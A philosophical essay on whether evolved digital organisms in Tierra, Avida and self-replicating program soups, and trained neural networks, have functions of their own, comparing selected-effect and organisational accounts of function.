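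Barnyard grass, a weed that grows in rice fields, is a clearer case than the hens. Farmers pull it up by hand when they recognise it, so plants that looked like rice were more likely to escape. About 1,000 years ago, a form with shoots that grow at a narrow angle evolved in the Yangtze region, and its seedlings resemble young rice as a result. *Hiding in plain sight* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2019) describes genomic evidence that the weed benefited from human cultivation, including continual weeding. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, by one of the researchers, suggests that this may be the only kind of mimicry in which a human is "the predator or dupe".

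We can't explain the weed's appearance without mentioning the farmers' intentions. Looking like rice was an advantage because the farmers meant to remove barnyard grass. But the function of the resemblance is to escape the farmers, so it doesn't come from their purpose. A function therefore isn't borrowed just because human intentions help to explain it. For it to be borrowed, people must have chosen the effect or arranged matters to favour it, as in Tierra.

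This condition at least partly supports Popa's view of the Holstein, since farmers chose the cows for their milk, but not her more general claim that human intentions make the functions of artificial life an extension of human purposes. Kingma is right that selection by people can produce real functions, but she does not show that all such functions are original.

### From horses to simulated creatures

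Similarly, in digital evolution, Lehman and colleagues compare selection by an experimenter's formula to breeding the fastest horses together, and competition without any particular target to natural selection.

One of their examples comes from later work by Sims. In 1994 he evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, along with the simple neural networks that controlled their joints. To get them to move across land, he scored each creature by its average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movements, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and gained speed by falling over. Some somersaulted to go further. Sims stopped this by giving the creatures time to fall before he began rewarding movement.

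Tallness spread because tall creatures reached a high measured speed by falling. Sims chose speed as the criterion, so to that extent the function of the creatures' height is borrowed from him. But he chose it to encourage walking or crawling, and he changed the test because the creatures fell instead. So even when an experimenter sets a target, the function of a trait that meets it may be only partly borrowed. Digital organisms have also evolved traits that defeated an experimenter's aim altogether.

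### EQU and the parasite

Avida lies between horse breeding and competition without a target. The researchers choose which operations to reward, as breeders choose which qualities they want. But nobody picks the parents, and the rewards affect only how fast the programs run.

Kingma's account fits the code for EQU well, because the code gained processor time for programs as milk gains food and protection for cows. This history makes the code's function look intrinsic, but Popa is right that it is largely borrowed, since Lenski and colleagues chose EQU and set the largest reward for it.

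EQU's function, however, isn't borrowed in quite the same way as the function of milk. People drink milk, but the researchers had no use for the answers to EQU, and could have written a much shorter program to get them. They chose to reward EQU because they wanted to find out how complex features evolve.

They also didn't choose how the programs would reach that target. An instruction in one program might have the function of holding an intermediate result that another program never produces. Similarly, a farmer who selects for milk doesn't choose which changes inside the cow will increase her milk supply. The function of computing EQU may be largely borrowed, while the functions of many instructions that contribute to it are not, or are borrowed only in the sense that they serve a borrowed end.

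Tierra's parasites are harder to fit into Popa's account. Ray set no criterion that rewarded running a neighbour's code, so the parasites could not have spread by meeting one. He also did not decide which parasites would survive, whereas the farmers did choose which weeds to pull up, even if they chose badly. Basl might still call the process artificial selection because Ray set it up, but that would not show that Ray selected for parasitism.

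Popa herself suggests that artificial life might shed light on biological autonomy if it developed traits and behaviours outside the constraints of the research programme or of human interests, for example by performing tasks completely different from those its makers intended. She treats this as a future possibility, but the parasite seems to have met much of the condition by 1991, since Ray had not intended its call to run another program's code.

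Popa could reply that parasites were within Ray's research programme, because Ray wanted diversity. But by that standard almost any new trait in Tierra would serve Ray's purposes, and we could not use the condition to work out where a particular trait's function came from.

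## Random code that began to copy itself

Every program in Tierra and Avida descends from one that a person wrote, so a sceptic can give that person some credit for the population's ability to reproduce. In several other systems, the programs start as random code, and reproduction begins only if some string of instructions happens to copy itself.

Andrew Pargellis of Bell Laboratories reported a system in which random code began to copy itself in *The Spontaneous Generation of Digital "Life"* (1996). Tyler (1996), in *Modelling of abiogenesis*, quotes a magazine article saying that its memory had 1,000 slots, 700 filled with random instructions and the rest empty. In a later version, according to *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000), a random sequence needed nine essential instructions to copy itself. But colonies also appeared in which members had only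 seven, because neighbours shared the pointers that mark which instruction runs next.

### A soup with no scoring rule

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) studied random beginnings on a much larger scale. Its main system is a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of a byte's 256 possible values are instructions in the system's language, such as adding one to a number, copying a byte or repeating a loop.

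In each round, or epoch, the system pairs programs at random. It joins each pair into one string of 128 bytes, runs the string from the beginning, and cuts it in two again. Since instructions and data share the same string, a running program can overwrite itself or its partner. The system doesn't score or copy programs, so a program multiplies only if its own instructions copy it over its partner. One replicator the researchers examined copies itself backwards, which works because its code reads the same in both directions.

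Replicators took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, and about as often when the researchers turned off random mutation. When they stopped the runs after 128 epochs, which is long enough for a replicator present at the start to spread, replicators had taken over in only 3 of 1,000. The researchers concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other, not because of lucky starting strings or mutations.

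*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the earlier study, has since qualified this conclusion. The earlier study could detect replicators only after they had filled much of the soup. The new one tests individual programs by running each with random partners for five generations and checking how many of its bytes survive. On average, the researchers had to test about 5 million programs from the soup to find the first replicator. With strings of random bytes, they had to test about 29 million, but only 450,000 if half the bytes were instructions. So interaction between programs isn't an especially good way to find a replicator, although a replicator can't spread without it.

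The appearance of a replicator and its spread through the soup therefore need different explanations. Luck may be enough to explain why the first one appears, but its descendants fill the soup because they copy themselves. The researchers set no criterion for them to meet, but they did choose the language. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, no replicator ever appeared, though handwritten ones spread easily. But, as in Tierra, choosing a world where something can happen is different from choosing which effect spreads in it.

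### Answers that earn a meeting

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added a task to a soup of this kind in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. Their experiment makes it possible to compare code they favoured with code they didn't, inside the same program.

They started with 2¹⁹ (524,288) programs of 32 random bytes each. The programs run on an emulation of the Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s. They live in 32 niches, each a grid of 128 by 128 places, and each niche has its own polynomial to compute, such as 2*n*, *n*² + *n* or *n*³. An epoch goes as follows:

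1. Every program has a 1-in-64 chance of a mutation, which replaces one of its bytes at random.
2. The system pairs programs, usually with a neighbour. One time in twenty it draws the partner from the whole population, so code can move between niches.
3. It tests the first program in each pair on three different inputs between 0 and 15.
4. If all three answers are right, the pair's chance of interacting is 1, less a penalty of up to 0.3 for long calculations. If any answer is wrong, the chance is 0.3.
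5. If the pair interacts, the system joins the two programs, runs the result and cuts it in two again.

A program that computes its polynomial correctly meets other programs more often, but it leaves no offspring if it can't copy itself. In Avida, by contrast, the population already has a copying routine, and the reward for a logic operation speeds it up.

The first replicators to spread, which Cicala and colleagues call Load–Push, are chains of paired instructions. One instruction in each pair loads two bytes, and the other pushes them into the partner's half of the memory. The chain has no loop, so it has to be long, and it fills all 32 bytes of the program.

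Later replicators use LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. The program only has to set a few values, such as where the copy should go, before running LDIR. A version the researchers tested needs just four bytes, which leaves 28 for other things.

The researchers counted a task as solved when at least a tenth of the programs in its niche gave the right answer for all 16 inputs. The number of solved tasks fell as Load–Push replicators spread, because they had no room for other code and overwrote programs that could compute polynomials. The number recovered and then grew as LDIR replicators took over, because they had room to both copy themselves and calculate.

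When the researchers removed the tasks, LDIR still replaced Load–Push, but more slowly, even though every pair then interacted and programs had more opportunities to copy themselves. LDIR replicators apparently won even without tasks because they survive mutation better. Most of their bytes can change without affecting the copying, whereas nearly every byte of a Load–Push program is part of the mechanism.

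In another set of runs, the researchers disabled LDIR and two of its close relatives but left LDD, which copies one byte at a time and so needs a loop. The LDD replicator they tested takes up eleven bytes. With tasks, LDD replicators consistently displaced Load–Push, though much more slowly than LDIR had. Without tasks, they still had not finished displacing it after ten million epochs.

### Copying and computing in one program

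The title of Cicala and colleagues' paper contrasts "self-replication" with "function", by which they mean solving problems. On the selected-effect account, an LDIR replicator that computes *n*² + *n* has at least two functions, and copying itself is more plausibly the original one.

The code that computes the polynomial is much like the code for EQU in Avida. Its function is to compute the polynomial, but that function comes largely from the people who set the test.

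The copying code spread without any such test. It is in today's programs because earlier programs with working copying code wrote themselves over their neighbours. A control experiment, in which the system itself copied the first program over the second, supports this explanation. The evolved programs that the researchers examined from this control left out the copying code and could use all 32 bytes for calculation. Programs in the control also did better at the harder tasks, solving quadratic polynomials in over 96 per cent of runs on average, compared with roughly 50 to 60 per cent when programs had to copy themselves. Programs that must copy themselves keep the copying code, despite the space it takes up, because they would leave no descendants without it.

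The tasks did affect which kind of copying code prevailed. LDD replicators reliably took over only when there were polynomials to compute, so they succeeded partly because they left room for code the experimenters rewarded. But the experimenters chose only the polynomials. They didn't choose compact copying code or reward short replicators for their own sake, so the code's function of copying the program doesn't seem to come from them.

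LDIR's function in a replicator might come from the engineers who designed the Z80. They included the instruction so that programmers could copy blocks of data, and it does the same thing in a replicator. The engineers also provided much of the copying mechanism, since populations without LDIR took far longer to evolve a compact replacement.

However, the engineers' purpose explains why the processor copies a block when it reads those two bytes, but not why the bytes are in the program. They were there at first by chance, and later because programs containing them had copied themselves. As with the weed that came to look like rice, people's purposes are part of the explanation but not the source of the function.

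In some programs, reproduction and calculation are harder to separate. One program that computes *n*³ also runs its LDIR instruction during the test, when the partner's half of the memory is blank. The loop that does the calculation then jumps back and forth between the original code and the new copy, and finally stops at an instruction in the copy. Without the copying, the program would presumably get the wrong answer. The LDIR instruction therefore contributes to both reproduction and calculation, and selection probably favoured it for both. Its contribution to reproduction looks original, but the calculation it helps with serves an end that the researchers chose.

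By contrast, a program that computes *n*² does no copying in most tests, where copying would waste steps and incur the penalty for long calculations. In those tests, the processor reads the two bytes of LDIR as part of the preceding instruction. But the system puts the test's input in a part of the processor that is set to zero during an interaction. When the processor finds a zero there, the program jumps into the middle of the preceding instruction, and the same two bytes then work as LDIR. If this arrangement spread because it saved steps, then saving steps is its function, but that function comes partly from the researchers, who introduced the penalty to see whether it would produce more efficient programs.

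### When copying becomes a function

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tagged every byte in one of their runs with the time and place it had entered the soup. They used the tags to trace the run's first replicator, which appeared at about epoch 2,355. Its copying code had no history of selection, so on the selected-effect account the code had no function yet.

The same was true of the first parasite's use of its host and the first program to compute EQU, but those programs inherited many parts that already had functions. The first replicator in a soup may inherit none. A random program that can't copy itself isn't malfunctioning, and it's hard to see how anything in the soup could malfunction until something there reproduces.

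Sometimes smaller pieces of code begin to copy themselves before whole programs do. In one soup that used a different language, Forth, a single byte could copy itself onto the first byte of its partner, and replicators that copied whole programs later built on it. By then the byte may have had a function of its own, but the same problem arises for the first such byte.

Under Millikan's definition, the copying code seems to have the function of copying from the second replicator onward, because that replicator is a copy of the first and exists because the first copied itself. Garson's version requires the code to have multiplied more than its rivals, but in a soup even one act of copying does this to some extent, because it turns one replicator into two and destroys another program.

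One copy is weak evidence of selection, though. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put a single working replicator into a random soup, it took over in only 22 per cent of runs. Half the time a replicator is the second program in its pair, so its partner's code runs first and may destroy it. A replicator that makes one copy and then disappears owes that copy to little more than luck. It seems more reasonable to say that the copying code acquires its function over the first few generations, as it becomes clear that replicators are common because they copy themselves. There is no exact moment when this happens, but the uncertain period is short. If replicators doubled in number every epoch, a single one would fill half the soup in 16 epochs.

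After that, copying code can malfunction. If a mutation destroys the copying instruction in a descendant, the remaining code no longer does what it is there for. The damaged program may still look just like a random string that never had a function.

Knierim and colleagues also produced replicators that never reach this stage. In some runs, they cancelled every interaction in which a program copied anything, so programs could change only by adding one to a byte or subtracting one from it. Programs capable of copying themselves still appeared in 40 per cent of runs within 50 million epochs. Their copying code might be identical to that of a successful replicator elsewhere, but they could leave no descendants, so on the selected-effect account their code isn't for copying.

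Some philosophers would say that the first replicator's code has a function as soon as it exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes forward-looking accounts, which define a trait's function by what it tends to contribute to keeping the trait in the population now or in future. Code that copies itself makes such a contribution from the start. But its tendency to spread can't explain how the first replicator arose. The experiments with random strings suggest that chance often explains this, so the selected-effect account seems right that the code has no function of the kind meant to explain its presence.

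In *A Functional Naturalism*, Nguyen gives a different reason for thinking that functions don't need a history. He imagines Eve, the first living cell that scientists build from non-living molecules. One part of Eve takes in nutrients and uses them to keep the cell alive. He thinks this is the part's function, even though Eve has no ancestors.

Nguyen uses a thought experiment to argue that the function does not come from the scientists' intentions. A scientist still knows how to build such cells but, after a blow to the head, confuses the part that uses nutrients with the part that stores information. She builds an exact duplicate of Eve, meaning the part that uses nutrients to store information. Nguyen argues that this part still has the biological function of using nutrients.

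The first replicator in a soup needs no such story, since nobody put its copying code there for any purpose. But Nguyen's argument depends on Eve being alive and needing the part to stay alive. A program that loses its copying code stays in the soup until something overwrites it, just as a working replicator does. Someone who accepts the argument about Eve could therefore still deny that the first replicator's copying code has a function.

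### Do crystals have functions too?

If a few rounds of copying can give random bytes a function, functions may seem too easy to acquire. Bedau (1991), in *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?*, raised this problem with crystals. As Nguyen summarises the argument, a population of crystals could undergo natural selection in a lifeless world where nothing was for anything. Suppose that crystals grow, split, and grow again from the pieces. Kinds that split more readily might become more common, yet, as Garson says, a crystal that doesn't split isn't malfunctioning. (Nguyen notes that Bedau later defended a view of life on which crystals count as alive, which few people accept.)

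Garson requires that the members of a population compete for a shared resource. He introduced this requirement to exclude long-lasting rocks, and it might exclude crystals too. The programs in a soup clearly meet it, because the number of places is fixed and every new copy replaces another program.

Garson argues that functions have to depend on real interactions if they are to be independent of minds. He contrasts populations whose members really affect one another with groups such as the wolves of Idaho, where an investigator decides where to draw the boundary. The programs in a soup form a population of the first kind, because the way the system pairs them determines which can affect one another. Researchers who counted only half of the programs would not change that.

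To exclude a pile of rocks grinding against each other, Garson earlier suggested that members of a population must affect many others, not just their immediate neighbours. Programs in a thoroughly mixed soup do this, but those on the grids of Cicala and colleagues mostly meet the four programs next to them. John Matthewson has argued that being a population is a matter of degree and that functions are too, but it's hard to believe that copying is any less the function of this code on a grid than in a mixed soup. Garson now admits that tumbling rocks can satisfy his condition.

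The programs meet his requirement of competition, but so do crystals growing in the same solution, because the dissolved material that one takes up is no longer available to the rest. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, defends Millikan's older requirement that only things produced by copying can have functions. That requirement excludes the rocks, but crystals that grow from pieces of other crystals arguably reproduce.

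Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, would not exclude such cases. He thinks a hard rock's resistance to erosion can be a real function, but an uninteresting one. When things multiply, a useful change spreads to many individuals, any of which may acquire the next useful change. Complex structures such as eyes can evolve this way. Things that last without multiplying don't get these extra chances, so selection among them produces very little.

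By this standard, the soups are fairly interesting. LDIR replicators spread, and calculations then evolved in the space the replicators left free. In an extended experiment with 64 niches, one 32-byte program computed *n*⁶ + *n*² + *n* by repeatedly multiplying a running total and adding one at the right moments.

Garson objects that a theory of function should fit the way biologists talk, and biologists don't say that rocks or clay crystals have functions of this kind. This is a reason to doubt a theory that implies crystals have functions, but it has little bearing on programs in a soup, because biologists have no comparably settled way of talking about them.

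The Load–Push replicator makes it hard to distinguish the programs from the crystals. Its standard form is two bytes repeated sixteen times, and it spreads by writing this pattern over whatever is next to it, much as a crystal extends its structure. An LDIR replicator with a polynomial to compute looks more like an organism, because it has distinct parts that do different things. Yet both kinds of program spread by copying themselves at the expense of other programs.

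Someone who denies that a crystal's splitting has a function should probably say the same about Load–Push code. They would then have to explain why the copying code in an LDIR replicator is different. Its greater complexity doesn't seem enough, since complexity comes in degrees and there is no obvious degree at which functions begin. It is more consistent to accept that copying is a function in both programs, and perhaps that splitting is one in crystals, and to conclude that having an original function is a smaller achievement than it sounds. The alternative is to require more than a history of selection, for instance that a trait help maintain the thing that has it.

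## Whether digital organisms maintain themselves and can be harmed

On the organisational account, a trait has a function only if it helps maintain the thing that has it, which is a stricter test than a history of selection. Digital organisms copy themselves very well, but it is much less clear that they maintain themselves.

### The heart and the candle flame

According to Mossio and colleagues, a trait has a function in a system if and only if

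1. the trait contributes to maintaining the system's organisation,
2. that organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait, and
3. the system is differentiated, meaning that it produces several distinct structures, each of which contributes to its upkeep in its own way.

The heart meets all three conditions. It pumps blood, which supplies cells with nutrients, removes their waste and helps keep the body's temperature steady. The body builds the heart and keeps it alive, and also produces lungs, kidneys and other organs that do different jobs. A diseased heart that no longer pumps properly fails the first condition but still meets the others, which is how the account allows for malfunction.

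An organism would fall apart without upkeep. Christensen and Bickhard, in *Function as Design versus Function as Usefulness*, contrast a cell with a rock. A rock stays in one piece long after the magma that formed it has cooled, and it does no work to restore itself if someone chips it. A cell has to work continually to stay as it is, and it dies if someone cuts it open.

A candle flame is a borderline case. It keeps the temperature high enough for burning, vaporises wax, and creates air currents that bring in oxygen and carry away waste gases. So the flame helps maintain itself, but people don't normally say that parts of a flame have functions. Mossio and colleagues use the third condition to exclude it, arguing that the many kinds of molecule in a flame together produce only one structure, the flame itself.

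This answer is a little too convenient. Vaporising wax and drawing in air look like different contributions, and whether they come from one structure or two seems to depend on how finely we describe the flame. If so, then in simple cases, at least, the account depends on an observer's choices more than its defenders would like.

Mossio and colleagues also distinguish functions from mere usefulness. Oxygen and food help maintain an animal, but the animal's organisation doesn't produce them, so they are useful to it but have no function in it.

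### What an Avida program keeps up

If Avida stopped executing one program that can perform EQU, the program's code would not decay. The electric charges that store it in an ordinary computer's main memory would leak away within a fraction of a second if the hardware did not keep renewing them, but the hardware does this for every program, including those that do nothing. In this respect the program is more like a rock than a cell, because it persists without doing anything to maintain itself.

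The program also depends on the computer for electricity, memory and the execution of its instructions. This dependence alone doesn't show that the program fails to maintain itself, because self-maintenance doesn't require independence from the environment, as Mossio and colleagues point out. Plants need the sun, and a candle flame needs wax that somebody supplied. Memory and a processor could be useful to a program as oxygen is to an animal. But the program's own activity would still have to help maintain the conditions it needs.

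The best candidate for self-maintenance is the code for EQU, which brings the program more processor time, but this extra time makes the program run faster and doesn't preserve its code. A program that performs no logic operations keeps its place just as securely until a neighbour's offspring replaces it. Copying can even end a program's existence, because the offspring sometimes replaces its parent.

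The program also does not build or repair its own boundary. A cell makes its membrane from molecules it has produced, whereas in Avida the system marks off each program's memory. The system also supplies the virtual processor, which TeachEngineering's *Introduction to the Avida Digital Life Platform* describes as the organism's default "body".

Avida's programs do better on differentiation, since the code for copying and the code for EQU do different things. Mossio and colleagues deny that functions exist in a set of identical molecules that only catalyse the production of more of their kind. They think functions could appear if some of the molecules began producing a membrane that helped keep raw materials in. The Load–Push replicators, with their repeated bytes, resemble the identical molecules. A program that copies itself and computes a polynomial is more differentiated, but its parts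 still don't keep one another in existence.

Tierra comes closer, because random errors damage programs as they sit in memory. The ancestor has no code for repairing this damage. But a parasite whose call finds a host avoids an error that would move it up the reaper's queue, so the call contributes something to that individual parasite's survival. However, the parasite does nothing to maintain the call, so the second condition is not met.

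If the system being maintained includes the laboratory, an evolved trait might have the secondary function of interesting researchers enough that they keep the computer running. Mossio and colleagues similarly allow that the sound of the heart might acquire a secondary function, because doctors use it in diagnosis and so help to keep patients alive. But the trait's function would be a poor example of an original function, because it depends so directly on what the researchers want.

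### A computational metabolism

Avida's developers call what its programs do a "computational metabolism". A program takes in numbers, transforms them and outputs the results, somewhat as a cell takes in chemicals and turns them into others. But a cell builds some of those chemicals into itself, whereas a program that computes the logic function EQU outputs the answer and is executed faster in return.

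*Is Metabolism Necessary?* (Boden, 1998) distinguishes three senses of "metabolism". In the weakest sense, a thing has a metabolism if it depends on energy to exist. Tierra's programs meet this condition because unplugging the computer destroys them.

A more demanding sense requires each creature to have its own supply of energy, which it uses up as it acts. Boden's example is a pair of robot "tortoises" that W. Grey Walter built around 1950. They moved around the floor and periodically stopped to recharge their batteries.

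Biologists normally use "metabolism" in a still stronger sense, in which an organism uses energy and matter to build and maintain its own body, and usually stores some energy for times when none is available. Boden objects that the weaker senses assume the body already exists, although explaining how living bodies form and persist is one of biology's main problems.

*Evolution of an Adaptive Sleep Response in Digital Organisms* (2007) describes a version of Avida in which programs obtain and store energy. Programs gain energy by completing tasks, and gain more when the relevant resource is plentiful. A program's stored energy determines its "metabolic rate", and programs with higher rates get more processor time.

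Boden regards energy levels in such programs as simulations of energy. That seems right about the stored number, but the number also controls access to a real resource, the processor. By contrast, Boden notes that when a creature in the computer game *Creatures* metabolises virtual glucose, there is no actual glucose. Avida's energy model therefore does more than represent metabolism, but the programs still don't spend energy on building or repairing themselves.

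Some people who present Avida have been cautious about the word. Discover (2005) quotes the assessment "Maybe not quite yet, but getting pretty close." In Avida-ED, a teaching version, the developers changed the term "metabolic rate" to "energy acquisition rate".

Boden concludes that life requires metabolism in the biologists' sense, and therefore that nothing in a purely virtual world is alive. She considers the objection that scientists could drop metabolism from the definition of life, just as many have added evolution. She replies that evolution's importance in biology is a reason to add it, but that there is no comparable reason to drop metabolism. She thinks those who want to drop it are already assuming that life is a matter of abstract organisation.

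Her reply puts the burden of proof on defenders of digital life, but it doesn't quite settle the matter. We know from biology why bodies that tend to fall apart need metabolism. It is less clear that something that doesn't fall apart needs metabolism to be alive, although defenders of digital life would then need to explain what makes it more than a stored file.

A computer can at least model self-maintenance. Boden describes a 1977 program by Milan Zeleny in which simulated catalysts turn nearby raw material into links that join into a membrane. The links sometimes disintegrate, but the membrane lets in more raw material while keeping the catalysts inside, so new links can repair it. Unlike Avida's programs, this model has a boundary that depends on continuing activity.

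Even so, the cell seems to fall short of Mossio and colleagues' definition, because its rules make links but not new catalysts. It therefore produces only one of the two structures it needs. Zeleny didn't consider it alive, and neither did Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, whose theory of life as self-production inspired it, because they held that living things must produce themselves in physical space.

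### Does copying count as upkeep?

Defenders of digital organisms can reply that a lineage in Avida has to keep copying its programs to survive. If they stop copying, other programs' offspring soon replace them. Perhaps we should look for self-maintenance in the lineage rather than in the individual program.

Organisational accounts need to account for reproduction in any case. Semen has the function of fertilising eggs, but fertilisation doesn't maintain the animal that produced the semen, and the resulting offspring didn't produce the semen. Saborido and colleagues answer that parent and offspring are stages of a single self-maintaining organisation that outlasts either of them. An individual also changes its material and form as it grows, but it remains the same organisation because each stage passes that organisation on to the next through a material connection. They argue that reproduction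 does the same over a longer period.

Their argument depends on the material connection. They quote the philosopher James Griesemer, who says that in reproduction parts of the parent become parts of the offspring, so reproduction is "no mere transmission or copying of form". Digital organisms reproduce by copying a string of instructions, which looks very much like copying a form.

However, a program in Tierra builds its offspring in a block of memory that it controls until the two divide. Those memory cells are arguably part of the parent first and part of the offspring afterwards. This might satisfy Griesemer's condition, but not Saborido and colleagues', which requires the parent to pass on a self-maintaining organisation. If the parent doesn't maintain itself, it has no such organisation to pass on.

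Rabbits would soon die out if they all stopped breeding, but if every program in Avida stopped copying, the whole population could sit unchanged in memory for as long as the computer kept running. A lineage that stops copying disappears because its rivals continue, not because its members wear out. Copying therefore helps a lineage keep its share of the available space against competitors, but it does not serve as upkeep.

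Tierra is again a better case for the defender. Random errors would eventually ruin every program there if copying stopped, so copying and selection against damaged programs together protect a *type* of program from decay. But copying replaces damaged individuals without repairing them.

In their organisational accounts, Gerhard Schlosser and Peter McLaughlin define functions by their contribution to producing a trait again, whether in the same individual or in a new one. Tierra's copying code might have a function on Schlosser's version if its causal relations were complex enough. Saborido and colleagues object that such definitions risk giving functions to the traits of a cancer, which promote their own growth at the body's expense. Their own version avoids this by requiring a trait to help maintain the whole system, a requirement Tierra's programs don't meet.

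### A new cell and an old parasite

In *Organism and Artifact?*, Holm bases his case for the organisational account on designed living things with no evolutionary past. He calls them "Paley organisms", after William Paley, who argued that the apparent design of living things was evidence of a designer.

Suppose engineers design a new kind of cell without copying any earlier prototype. Its membrane keeps in the materials that its metabolism needs, and its metabolism renews the membrane. On the organisational account, the membrane has a function as soon as this cycle is working. Although the engineers' intentions explain why the cell first had a membrane, the cell's own activity explains why it still has one a week later, so the function need not derive from the engineers.

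On the selected-effect account, as Millikan and Garson understand it, the membrane has no function yet, except perhaps one derived from its designers. Basl would disagree, because he counts design as a form of selection. The table compares the two accounts on this cell and three other cases.

| Trait | Selected-effect function? | Organisational function? |
|---|---|---|
| An animal's heart | Yes | Yes |
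| A candle flame's air currents | No | No, if the flame counts as a single structure |
| The membrane of the first cell of a new design | No | Yes |
| The call in a Tierran parasite with many parasitic ancestors | Yes | No |

Christensen and Bickhard think Millikan's accidental double counts against the selected-effect account. On that account the double has no functions, but this lack would make no difference to anything it did, which is odd if functions are real features of organisms.

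But a difference in history alone can be real, as it is between a banknote and a perfect forgery. The history of a parasite's call explains why so many programs in Tierra contain it. An account on which the call has no function leaves this unexplained, just as the selected-effect account doesn't explain how a new cell's membrane helps the cell survive. It seems more reasonable to accept two concepts of function than to use either one to explain both cases. Tierra's parasites then have selected-effect functions, but not the kind that consists in helping an organism maintain itself.

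### Must a function be good for anything?

A working heart seems good for an animal and a failing one bad. *A Unifying Theory of Biological Function* (van Hateren, 2017) describes this as puzzling because lifeless nature contains nothing similar. According to McLaughlin, a trait's effect is its function only if the effect is good for some system and this benefit helps to produce or maintain the trait.

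Bedau also thinks that saying something happens for the sake of an end implies that the end is good in some way. Selection among his crystals serves no purpose, he thinks, because surviving and multiplying aren't good for a crystal. On this view, a parasite's call would have a purpose only if reproducing were good for the parasite, or good in some other way. The parasite's history of selection can't show this, since the crystals have such a history too.

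Christensen and Bickhard argue that even the selected-effect account presupposes value. They say that selection favours a mutation only if it is useful, and that calling something useful implies that it is good in some way. But selection only requires that a trait lead to more copies. Smoothness is "useful" in this sense to the ball bearings in Schaffner's machine, though the bearings need not benefit from it. The selected-effect account therefore doesn't require a function to be good for its bearer, which is also why it may seem to attribute functions to too many things.

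Even if functions don't require a good, we can still ask whether digital organisms have a good. The philosopher Gary Varner derived the interests of organisms from the selected-effect functions of their parts. Holm objects in *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology* (2012) that, on this view, an artificial organism without a history of natural selection has no interests except those derived from others. He bases interests on self-maintenance instead, and thinks this explains why organisms have interests in a sense that artefacts don't.

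Holm also wants to avoid conflicts between what a part is supposed to do and what is in the organism's interest. Such a conflict could arise in the OncoMouse. If its tumours have a function, as Kingma thinks, then inferring the mouse's interests directly from its selected-effect functions would imply that cancer is good for it. A similar conflict arises in Avida when a program's copying code does what selection favoured, but the offspring lands on the program and destroys it.

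On Holm's account, the programs in Avida probably have no interests, because they don't maintain themselves. A researcher who disables a program's code for EQU damages the program, as someone might damage a text file, but doesn't harm it. A designed cell that renewed its own membrane would have interests, even if its makers regarded it only as a tool.

If we instead extended Varner's approach to anything with selected-effect functions, a Tierran parasite would have an interest in reaching a host's copying routine. A hyper-parasite would harm the parasite by capturing its processor, and a researcher would harm it by removing every host. Basl's view that artefacts can have interests of their own also suggests that digital organisms could have them.

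The accounts also differ about how bad a particular failure is. Christensen and Bickhard judge a failure by how many of an organism's other processes depend on the one that fails, so heart failure is much worse than mild short-sightedness. In an Avida program, losing the code for EQU would slow everything else the program does, while losing the copying code could leave its logic operations working normally. Their test could therefore rank the loss of EQU as worse, even though losing the copying code is fatal for the lineage.

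Showing that a program has interests would not show that anyone has a duty to it. In Holm's and Basl's sense, something has interests if things can go better or worse for it, which both think can be true of things that feel nothing. Basl argues that the interests of things without feelings don't matter morally, so on his view deleting a parasite's hosts might be bad for the parasite without being wrong.

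## Trained neural networks: whether training gives them functions

As with the parasites in Tierra, nobody writes the inner workings of a neural network. People write the rules of training, and what works during training determines what the network becomes. But a network has no offspring, so training may not be selection. In that case, the parts of a network might have no functions except those the network's makers give them.

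### How training works

A neural network is a large formula that turns numbers into other numbers. It has layers of simple units, each of which adds up the signals it receives and passes on a result. Every connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, typically have billions of weights. They take in text and give a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. To write an answer, the computer picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

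The weights begin as random numbers, so at first the output is gibberish. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Run the network on some examples.
2. Score the outputs, either with an error to lower or with a reward to raise.
3. Calculate, for every weight, how the score would change if that weight were slightly larger.
4. Move every weight a little in the direction that improves the score.

The numbers from step 3 make up the gradient, and following it to lower an error is gradient descent. For a single connection, the change in weight is

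Δw = −η × a × d

where a is the signal the connection carried, d is how fast the error would grow if the receiving unit got more input, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. A connection that carried no signal stays as it was.

Language models usually go through two kinds of training. In pretraining, the network predicts the next word in an enormous amount of text, and its error is larger the less probability it gave to the word that came next. In reinforcement learning, the network writes whole answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a program that checks a sum, or another network that predicts people's ratings. Training on people's ratings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

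### One network or many rivals?

Neural network training usually keeps one set of weights and overwrites it at every step, whereas Avida holds many programs at once. The old weights don't compete with the new ones. In this respect, a network is more like a person who learns than a species that evolves or is bred.

The changes made in training are also directed. A mutation in Avida happens whether or not it will help, and selection acts on it afterwards. In training, the gradient gives the direction of improvement for every weight before the weight is changed, which looks more like a designer comparing plans than like selection. If a function depends on what earlier versions of a thing did, a change that has not yet been tried seems to lack the history it would need to have one.

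However, the calculation isn't purely hypothetical, because Δw depends on the signal that the connection actually carried on a real example. After millions of steps, the connection's weight reflects its part in many earlier outputs, much as a surviving synapse reflects its past activity.

Researchers can also train a network without calculating a gradient. They make many copies, change each one at random, score them all, and move the original towards the copies that scored well. With small changes and enough copies, the average step is close to the one the gradient would give. It seems arbitrary to count this as selection but not count gradient descent, which finds almost the same step more quickly. But defenders of selected-effect functions can't rely on that argument, because on their account functions depend on history, not results, as Millikan's accidental double shows.

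A better reply is to look for competitors inside the network. In a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, the network writes several answers to the same question, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Kinds of answer that beat the average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. The network actually produces these answers, and each one is actually scored. Because the probabilities of all the kinds of answer must add up to 1, one kind can become more likely only if others become less likely. This is close to the competition within a population that Garson's definition requires.

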